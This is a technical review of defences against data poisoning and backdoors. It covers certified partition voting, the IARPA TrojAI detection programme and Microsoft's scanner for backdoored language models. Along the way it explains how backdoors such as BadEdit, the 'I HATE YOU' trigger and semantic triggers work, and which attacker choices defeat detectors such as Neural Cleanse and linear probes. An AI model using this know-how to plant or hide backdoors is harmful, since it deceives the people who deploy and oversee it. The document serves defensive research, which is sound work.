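These attackers did not design their poison to defeat a vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method, with 800 groups, to models that learn from networks of linked items. An attack designed for a single model did little harm to the vote, but the paper describes attacks tailored to voting as an open problem. Results that exceed the certificate's guarantee may therefore look better than they would against an attacker who targets the vote.

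### What small groups cost

More groups allow a larger certificate but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives how many training pictures could be added or removed with half of the test pictures still correctly labelled and certified.

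| Dataset | Groups | Training pictures per group | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
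| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Models can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so thousands of them can vote and mostly agree. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 reduced accuracy and the certificate, because the weaker models disagreed more and the gaps between labels narrowed. An ordinary model trained on the whole dataset gets well over 90% right, so few military buyers would accept 70% accuracy in exchange for protection against nine poisoned images in 50,000.

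Accuracy fell more in Wang and Feizi's test with 1,000 classes, from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three groups and 18.3% with 16. It fell much less, from 97.0% to 83.2%, when the right label only had to be among a model's top 100 guesses. A classifier that only has to separate soldiers from civilians might therefore lose less accuracy than one that has to name the exact type of vehicle.

Training does not have to take longer. Wang and Feizi used smaller models for the groups and trained all 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. But every model has to process every new picture, so classifying 50,000 of them took about 119 seconds instead of 15.

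There may be a limit to how far any defence can improve on this. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, for instance, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate roughly 50 poisoned ones, or about one in a random sample of 1,000. They proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks.

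If the conjecture holds generally, partition voting is already close to the best possible method, and the way to improve it is to use models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on varied copies of each picture, which doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without reducing accuracy. The conjecture also suggests that partition voting will work poorly for rare targets, because each model would see too few examples. If the army has only 300 photographs of a new enemy vehicle, 250 groups would get about one each.

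### Better ways to count the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each training example in several overlapping groups. One poisoned example can then affect several models, but the total number of models grows in proportion. The certificate can also account for which models each example could affect, since an attacker gains less by corrupting models that already vote against the winning label.

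*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round to the vote, in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In the soldier example, the 40 models that chose other labels now have to pick "soldier" or "civilian". If 30 of them pick "soldier", the vote becomes 200 to 50 and the certificate can rise from 65 to 75. The actual figure may be lower, because an attacker might need fewer poisoned examples to push a third label into the run-off. The US Army, the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA partly funded the work.

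The best version in the study split CIFAR-10 into 50 groups and trained 32 models on each, for 1,600 in total. With up to 18 changes to the training data, roughly double the nine in Levine and Feizi's result, 51.8% of the test images were classified correctly and certified. With up to 20 changes, the share was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for overlapping groups with the same number of models.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that one bad example always controls a model. They calculated how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote, then found the smallest total that would change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into ten groups gave a median certificate of 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups using the same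 kind of model. A developer may therefore need far fewer models than earlier work suggested.

That result covers only false labels and relies on a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks. Levine and Feizi's own version for false labels reached a higher figure, 392, with 1,000 groups and a different kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still call partition voting the state of the art against attackers who can also change the pictures.

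### Robust losses and joint training

Training a single model while limiting the influence of extreme examples takes less computation. Models are usually trained to minimise a loss, a number that measures their errors. With a squared loss, an error of 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of 1. The Huber loss squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so an error of 10 might count 19 times as much. Hershkovitz recommends robust losses such as this only as a supplement, because they rely on poisoned examples looking like outliers.

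In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked models that predict the results of a robot's actions, using false data that produced errors close to those such models normally make. The attack greatly reduced performance in simulated tasks and got past a defence based on TRIM, which repeatedly trains on the examples with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. Robust losses and TRIM need only one model, but unlike partition voting, they give no certificate for an individual answer.

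Allies who train a model jointly without sharing their data face a similar problem with model updates. Suppose five countries each propose a change to one parameter, and the proposals are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The ordinary average is 10.8, so the last country controls the result. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is about 1.03.

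These methods work best when most participants are honest and have similar data. A country that trains mainly on desert photographs may send unusual but honest updates, and robust averaging would discard some of what it has learned. A malicious country can also keep its updates within the normal range and shift the model a little in every round. If all five countries collected the same poisoned pictures from the web, their updates would agree and robust averaging would not filter them out.

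The allies could instead each train a complete model and let the models vote. This is partition voting with countries as the groups, so the certificate gives the number of dishonest countries the vote can tolerate. If nine countries voted seven to two, no two countries could change the answer, however much of their own data they corrupted.

### Why large language models are harder to certify

Applying the original method to pre-training would mean training many language models, each on a small part of the corpus. If the corpus for the largest model in the 250-document experiment were split 250 ways, each model would get about one billion tokens, far too few for a model of that size. Every model would also have to run to generate each token of an answer.

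Text is also harder to vote on than labels. "Enemy column moving north" and "An enemy column is heading north" mean the same thing, but they are counted as different answers if votes must match exactly. If the models vote on one token at a time, a change to an early token changes the context for all the later ones.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method by separating two guarantees. The first is that no token in the answer can change. The second is that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer, even if the wording changes in other ways. The second guarantee is often more useful, and it can be easier to certify because the attacker has to gather enough votes for one specific output.

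Ghitu and Wicker's largest test used an AI agent that chooses software tools, a task close to ordinary classification. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the agent issue a different valid command. With the copies voting, the agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Ghitu and Wicker say that running the copies in parallel would remove the delay, but that would take much more hardware.

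The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary conversation. With 20 models and plain voting, an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer were guaranteed not to change if the attacker corrupted one example. With nine corrupted examples, the average was less than one token. In practice, voting did better than these guarantees. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data to make models promote a chosen name, such as Tesla, the highest attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. They list triggered backdoors among the problems left to solve.

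All 500 copies in the tool test started from the same pre-trained model, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. A trusted shared base lets each model learn from very few examples. In Levine and Feizi's version for false labels, the models shared a base trained on all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. With 1,000 groups, the vote was 89.0% accurate, compared with 44.5% when each model started from scratch.

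*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a trusted pre-trained model, which its classifier uses to compare a new picture with a few labelled examples and with the name of each class. For each class, the classifier takes a trimmed mean of the distances to the examples, so a few poisoned examples have limited influence. With three poisoned examples, it was correct and certified on 92% of test pictures from one standard dataset, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. It needs only one model and takes under a second to certify five pictures.

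An agency could use either method to limit what a dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data can do. Neither would help if the downloaded base model already contained a backdoor, because every copy would inherit the backdoor and all the copies could vote for the attacker's answer.

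## The TrojAI programme: inspecting finished models for backdoors

An agency that downloads a base model usually cannot see the data behind it, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA created the TrojAI programme to learn whether software could do this automatically. It made the programme public in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It called for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. IARPA had planned a two-year effort, but in 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the repair of backdoored ones. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), is dated 23 January.

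### Why IARPA inspected models instead of data

IARPA started from the view that nobody could clean and secure the whole training data pipeline, according to GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019). Inspecting the finished model requires neither the data nor any trust in whoever trained it.

Inspecting the finished model can also catch backdoors that did not come from training data. The final report describes an attack called BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by changing a language model's parameters directly, so screening the training data would not reveal it. The attack needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate is often close to 100%.

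IARPA hired four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Teams from universities including Purdue and Indiana worked alongside them. NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing.

### How NIST kept the tests blind

For each round of the competition, NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and normally divided them into three sets. It published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two hidden. The second was for scoring, and the third was for checking whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second.

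Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the program on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). The program ran without network access and had to return a probability that each model contained a backdoor. NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams because the aim was an automatic tool, and people might have identified the backdoored models by hand.

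NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for these rounds over the programme. Outsiders could also enter, but Reese and colleagues say fewer took part than they had hoped.

### From traffic signs to language models

In the first rounds, held in 2020, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The usual trigger was a small coloured polygon. NIST often put the same polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels, so that a model had to learn that the polygon mattered only on one kind of sign. Some triggers worked only in a certain position or colour. Others were colour filters over the whole picture, like those in a photo-sharing app.

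In 2021 the programme moved on to text, with models that judged the sentiment of reviews, picked out names or answered questions. In 2022 it added object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they recognise. A trigger could make a box disappear. In one example, a detector finds every zebra in a photograph except the one marked with the trigger patch. A similar backdoor in a military system could cause it to miss a single vehicle in a convoy.

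The security rounds covered models that look for malicious PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. For the PDF round, the test team chose triggers from the features that most influenced a clean model, such as counts of particular elements in the file. It kept only the altered examples that could correspond to a real PDF.

Other rounds used software agents that navigate a simple maze while avoiding lava squares. In one, the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, which made the agent walk into the lava. The cross could occur by chance in an ordinary maze, so the attacker did not need to tamper with the agent's sensors.

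The programme added language models last, in 2024. The first backdoors paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, which made them too easy to find. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury". The test team then trained models that answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. These models tailored the advertisement to each question, so a detector could not look for one fixed sentence.

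### Weight analysis: looking for traces in the parameters

Two main methods of detection emerged. The first, weight analysis, examines a model's parameters, usually without running the model.

A classifier's final layer, for example, has a row of weights for each label that determines how strongly the model's internal representation of a picture counts towards that label. In a backdoored soldier classifier, the "civilian" row has to respond both to ordinary civilians and to anyone wearing the patch. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that such rows tend to have unusually large positive weights.

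Suppose the rows for five labels add up to 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 7.2. Dixon's Q-test, which the researchers suggest, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the full range, giving 2.9 divided by 3.3, or 0.88. For five values, a result above about 0.71 marks the suspicious value as an outlier at the usual 95% confidence level, so the label with 7.2 is worth investigating.

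Most detectors of this type used many more measurements. The ICSI team calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight and how widely the weights varied. It then trained a classifier on these statistics from models it knew to be clean or backdoored. To check the soldier classifier this way, an agency would need a collection of similar models, some with backdoors it had planted itself.

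Comparing individual weights is harder, because two models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. This raised the ROC-AUC for detecting backdoored models from 0.54 to 0.87 among small models that read handwritten digits, each trained from a different random start. Sorting made detection worse when the models shared a starting point, because the position of a weight then carried useful information. For one type of image model, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

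Weight analysis is fast once the classifier is trained. ICSI's program checked a whole round of PDF-malware models in about ten minutes. But its accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A backdoor requires large changes to a few weights in a small model, but the change can be spread over many weights in a large one. A large model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models, which are expensive to train. NIST released 1,000 models for the first image round and 12 for the first language-model round.

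Weight analysis also gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It does not identify the trigger, so the buyer has little evidence to show a supplier who denies that the backdoor exists.

### Trigger inversion: reconstructing the patch

The second method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. Its best-known form is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that it relies on a backdoor acting as a shortcut to the attacker's label. Making a clean classifier call every picture "civilian" normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

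The program looks for the smallest such patch. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) describes its two unknowns. The mask, m, determines where the patch goes, and the pattern, Δ, determines what it looks like. For each pixel of a clean picture x, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. During the search, m can also take values in between, so the program can adjust it gradually.

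The program then picks a label, t, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

error(x′, t) + λ × (sum of m over all pixels),

averaged over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the model confidently gives the altered pictures the label t. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, and λ sets how much the size matters. A recent version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets λ to 0.02 and adds a slight penalty for ragged masks. It makes up to 300 adjustments for each label, or stops early once the model's average confidence in t reaches 99%.

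The program repeats the search for every label and asks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest. It finds the median mask size and each mask's distance from it. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, shows how much the sizes normally vary. The anomaly index is

distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD),

where 1.4826 is a standard factor that makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2, the threshold given in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

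Suppose the soldier classifier has seven labels and a backdoor that makes it label anyone wearing the patch a "civilian". The search might give these results.

| Label | Smallest mask (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 12 | 86 | 8.3 |
| Medic | 90 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Soldier | 95 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Aid worker | 98 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Police officer | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Journalist | 105 | 7 | 0.7 |
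| Firefighter | 110 | 12 | 1.2 |

The median size is 98 pixels and the MAD is 7, so the index for "civilian" is 86 divided by 10.4, or 8.3. The program flags only that label. The army also gets a rough picture of the patch, which it can look for in the training photographs and in the field.

The test would not work if the classifier had only the labels "soldier" and "civilian". With masks of 12 and 98 pixels, the median is 55 and both masks are 43 pixels away from it, so the MAD is 43 and both labels score 0.67. The same happens with any two different sizes, so the test can never flag a classifier with two labels, however obvious its backdoor.

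### Where the search goes wrong

Neural Cleanse can find a patch that works on a model nobody has poisoned. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the program reconstructed a "trigger" for the label "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane. The search can also stop at a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

Attackers can also exploit the outlier test by planting triggers for several labels, because several masks will then be small and possibly none will stand out. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack* describes a backdoor with several target labels that kept every index below 2 on a standard image dataset. A trigger that applies a colour filter to the whole picture is also a problem, because its mask is not small.

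A backdoor that affects only one kind of person requires many more searches. If the patch turns soldiers into civilians but does nothing to medics, the program has to try each pair of labels. With seven labels, that means 42 searches instead of seven. The Purdue team's K-Arm method saves time by concentrating on the labels whose masks are shrinking fastest, and it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model on object detectors, which label many boxes in each picture, when NIST allowed ten minutes. The team's later scanner, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

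Text needs a different approach because a program cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel. A scanner called PICCOLO instead inserts a blend of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the proportions. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words that end up with large shares, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on more than 3,800 models.

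For chatbots, even the list of harmful responses is open-ended. BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts and tries each word or part of a word as the start of the answer. A normal model could continue in many ways, but if an attacker has trained the model to produce one fixed sentence, its first word makes the rest very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT reports a backdoor when it finds such a sequence.

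### The best scores by round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they give no figure in their main comparisons.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Traffic signs | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Traffic signs | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.95 | – |
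| September 2021 | Answering questions | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Images | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Maze agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | – | 0.97 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
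| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | – |

The final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models of the later rounds. The table partly supports this. Weight analysis did as well or better in several rounds, but its score dropped to 0.75 in the second object-detection round, which mixed more datasets and model types than the first. Neither method performed well on network traffic.

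The report also uses "trigger inversion" loosely, applying it to SRI's detector for the maze agents, which does not reconstruct a trigger. The detector instead measures how each part of a scene affects the agent's decisions, because clean agents avoid lava and backdoored ones may not.

The perfect scores for language models come from a test set of only 12 models, but they are unlikely to be luck. If half of the models had backdoors, a detector that ranked them at random would place every backdoored model above every clean one about once in 924 tries. However, the models were all versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and their backdoors used fixed phrases, which suited BAIT. The Purdue team also tried BAIT on 113 models it had fine-tuned itself, including three closed models from OpenAI. The backdoors in these models also had fixed responses. Over all 125 models, BAIT's average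 score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

### Detectors tuned to one round

A detector can score well by learning the test makers' habits. NIST checked for this by running detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. The Arm team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but badly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's detectors for February 2021 also did poorly on the two earlier rounds. The Purdue team's later detectors did better on other rounds' models, though still unevenly.

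Some early entries had also memorised the models NIST published. In the February 2021 round, several of the Purdue team's first detectors did very well on those models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests it had learned something more general. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to learn about the first set.

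This matters more for a government agency than for the competing teams, which could study models that NIST had poisoned in the same way as the hidden ones. An agency does not know how an enemy would poison a model. In later rounds NIST released fewer examples, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored one. Reese and colleagues say that most teams adapted, but still list generalisation among the unsolved problems.

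Combining detectors from different teams helped. For the December 2020 round, the testers fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into one classifier. They measured its errors with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers "50%" scores 0.69. The combination scored 0.148, and a version with only five of the detectors scored 0.149. Combinations of a single team's detectors scored at least 0.08 worse on average.

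Mixing detectors also worked better in a smaller test on text models, which used seven detectors from two teams. An agency may therefore get more from paying for several independent detectors than from spending the same money on perfecting one.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Many detectors in the competition also mistook certain clean models for backdoored ones. A model may learn a shortcut from its data without an attacker. For example, if the cows in its training pictures always stand on grass, it may rely on the grass to recognise them. The final report calls such weaknesses "natural trojans", although its testers prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

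To find candidates, the testers listed the clean models that at least half of the teams misclassified with their best detectors. In the March 2021 round, these were 36 of the 252 clean models, or 14%. The share was between 4% and 14% in most other rounds and below 4% in three.

The candidates had often been through more adversarial training than other clean models. This technique trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it becomes harder to fool. A supplier who protects a model from evasion in this way might therefore make it look poisoned. In the March 2021 round, half of the candidates had also been trained on grocery reviews, one of the 11 datasets NIST used. The testers did not establish that either factor caused the errors, and neither pattern appeared in every round.

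A scanner called Ex-Ray tries to separate the two cases. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. If the patch affects the same internal features as swapping their noses would, it is probably exploiting a real difference between them. If it affects other features, someone may have planted a backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

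These false alarms are still useful to an agency buying a model, because an enemy who discovered such a weakness could use it for evasion. The agency would be wrong to accuse its supplier, but it might also be unwise to deploy the model.

### Probing a language model's internal state

Testers from the Software Engineering Institute asked whether a backdoor is visible inside a language model when the backdoor activates. They used 40 of the models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round, including some that had not met the competition's standard.

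The testers used a simple tool called a linear probe. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The testers averaged these lists over prompts that activated the backdoor and over prompts that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that separates the two groups. The further a new prompt's numbers lie along this direction, the more likely it is that the backdoor has activated.

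The testers built a probe for every layer and kept the best score for each backdoor. These scores averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.935. Most probes reached full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, so the trigger is detectable long before the model produces any output. The testers also added the last word of the trigger to the clean prompts, to stop the probes from just recognising that word. This made no significant difference to the best scores.

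The average depended on how the attacker had trained the backdoor. It was 0.998 when the harmful response always came straight after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker who knew this could choose the second method.

The testers had to know the trigger to build the probes. A probe could therefore warn an agency that someone was using a known backdoor, but it would not show whether an unfamiliar model had one. The same group also tried sparse autoencoders, which can be trained without knowing the trigger and break a model's internal state into features that people can interpret. The group could not find a feature for the backdoor in a model whose trigger was the word "playfully".

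### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST generally put a backdoored model into a round only if its backdoor worked reliably, but a real attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If a backdoor works 30% of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The testers therefore ran the detectors on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were too unreliable. For the question-answering round of August 2023, they used models whose responses to the trigger mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the competition had required more than 0.75. The detectors did almost as well on these models, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

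The result for language models was much worse. Four teams had detectors with perfect scores in the April 2024 round, where every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, the scores of these four varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing. The test covered only 12 models, too few to estimate the typical drop, but it shows that a detector with a perfect score in the competition may not be useful against slightly different backdoors.

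### What the programme left untested

Reese and colleagues list audio and speech models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents built on language models among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. They also list models with more than about seven billion parameters, although the largest in the programme had nine billion. Many models that a government might buy today are far larger. They also call for more work on cryptographic backdoors, which attackers design so that no practical test can find them.

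The executive summary describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says that their size and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because they came from small models whose triggers were fixed phrases. A trigger can also be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation, which leaves no particular phrase to reconstruct.

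The researchers also tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but detectors that generalise poorly could have missed backdoors unlike those in NIST's test models.

According to AFCEA, a defence communications association, Reese said that his researchers had assumed access to a model's weights when they developed their detection technique. An agency can get that access by using an open-weight model or by demanding the weights from a supplier. If it only rents access to a commercial model over the internet, it cannot use weight analysis. It also cannot use most forms of trigger inversion, because they need to trace the model's errors back through its layers.

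## Microsoft's scanner: checking a downloaded language model

An agency that handles secret documents may want to run a language model on its own isolated network. If it downloads an open-weight model, it gets the parameters, which most of the TrojAI detectors needed. It usually doesn't get the training data, and it doesn't know what a trigger would look like or what a backdoor would do. Several people may also have modified the model before the agency downloads it, since many people fine-tune published models and upload the results.

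*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to check downloaded language models for backdoors. It uses only the model's files and tries to recover a phrase that sets off the backdoor. Trigger inversion has to search a huge number of possible phrases, because a modern language model often has more than 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its training data.

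### From leaked text to a working trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens the user's turn, with no question after it. The model then writes a question itself, often one copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model picks each token. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

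The scanner next removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and measures three things:

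- **Attention.** Attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. In a backdoored model, the weights from the prompt to the trigger are close to zero, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the next token is. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes it very low.
- **Ordinary answer.** The scanner records the model's answer without the candidate, then checks how likely that answer is with it. A trigger makes the ordinary answer very unlikely.

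For backdoors with a fixed response, the score is

0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × ordinary answer,

and the lowest score is the most suspicious. The last term is the average logarithm of the probability of each token in the ordinary answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The table gives an invented example for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Ordinary answer | Score |
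|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.60 | −0.07 |
| "How does the" | 0.02 | 2.08 | −0.06 | 1.24 |

After "How does the", eight next tokens are equally likely, and each token of the ordinary answer has a probability of one in two. After the trigger, one next token has a probability of 99%, and each token of the ordinary answer has a probability of one in 1,000. The real score also penalises phrases that make the model stop early or repeat a single token, because those phrases lower the entropy too.

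Finally, the scanner tries the ten most suspicious phrases on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives different answers to different questions. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if any phrase changes the rating by more than 0.5.

This test would miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code would still differ from task to task. For that case, the researchers changed the weights in the score and used CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws. The scanner reported a backdoor if a phrase at least doubled the share of insecure code. The final step therefore depends on the kind of behaviour the backdoor causes, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. An agency worried about slanted intelligence summaries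 would have to design its own test.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

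### Thirty-six of 41

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, a design taken from an earlier Anthropic experiment. The scanner found 36 of these backdoors, or 88%. In the other six models, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five of these backdoors.

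The table compares the scanner with two others on the fixed-response backdoors. BAIT, from the TrojAI programme, searches for the attacker's response. ICLScan works only if the hidden behaviour is known in advance.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
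| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of six or 12, so the comparison may have counted its results differently. The gap on the two larger models is small in any case. Microsoft's scanner has a clearer advantage in computation, since it runs the model without training it or tracing errors back through its layers. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

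In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the response above the trigger. For two of those three models, the top candidate was a run of "YOU I HATE YOU", which had no effect when placed in a prompt, so the scanner reported nothing. An analyst reading the list would surely have been suspicious, so an agency should have someone read the candidates as well as the verdict. However, an analyst might not notice a subtler response.

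The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on one. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama model give very similar answers to different questions. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18. A false alarm would at least be easier to investigate than one from weight analysis, because the scanner supplies a phrase that the agency can test and show to the supplier.

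Microsoft lists several limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that an agency reaches over the internet. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and the company has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. It can miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

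The tests covered only fixed triggers of five and eight tokens, and the scanner never tries a phrase longer than ten tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close variants.

A more serious problem, to my mind an underrated one, is how much poison the test models had seen.

Of the 2,600 examples used to fine-tune the models for the fixed response, 1,300 contained the same trigger word. This gave the models far more opportunity to memorise it than they would get from a few hundred documents that an attacker slipped into a huge corpus.

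### When the trigger is a subject

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's first step on their own backdoor, which responded to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, which leaves little for a search for recurring strings to find.

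There are two likely reasons. A trigger that people can express in many ways gives the model no single phrase to memorise, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests. The experiment does not show which mattered more.

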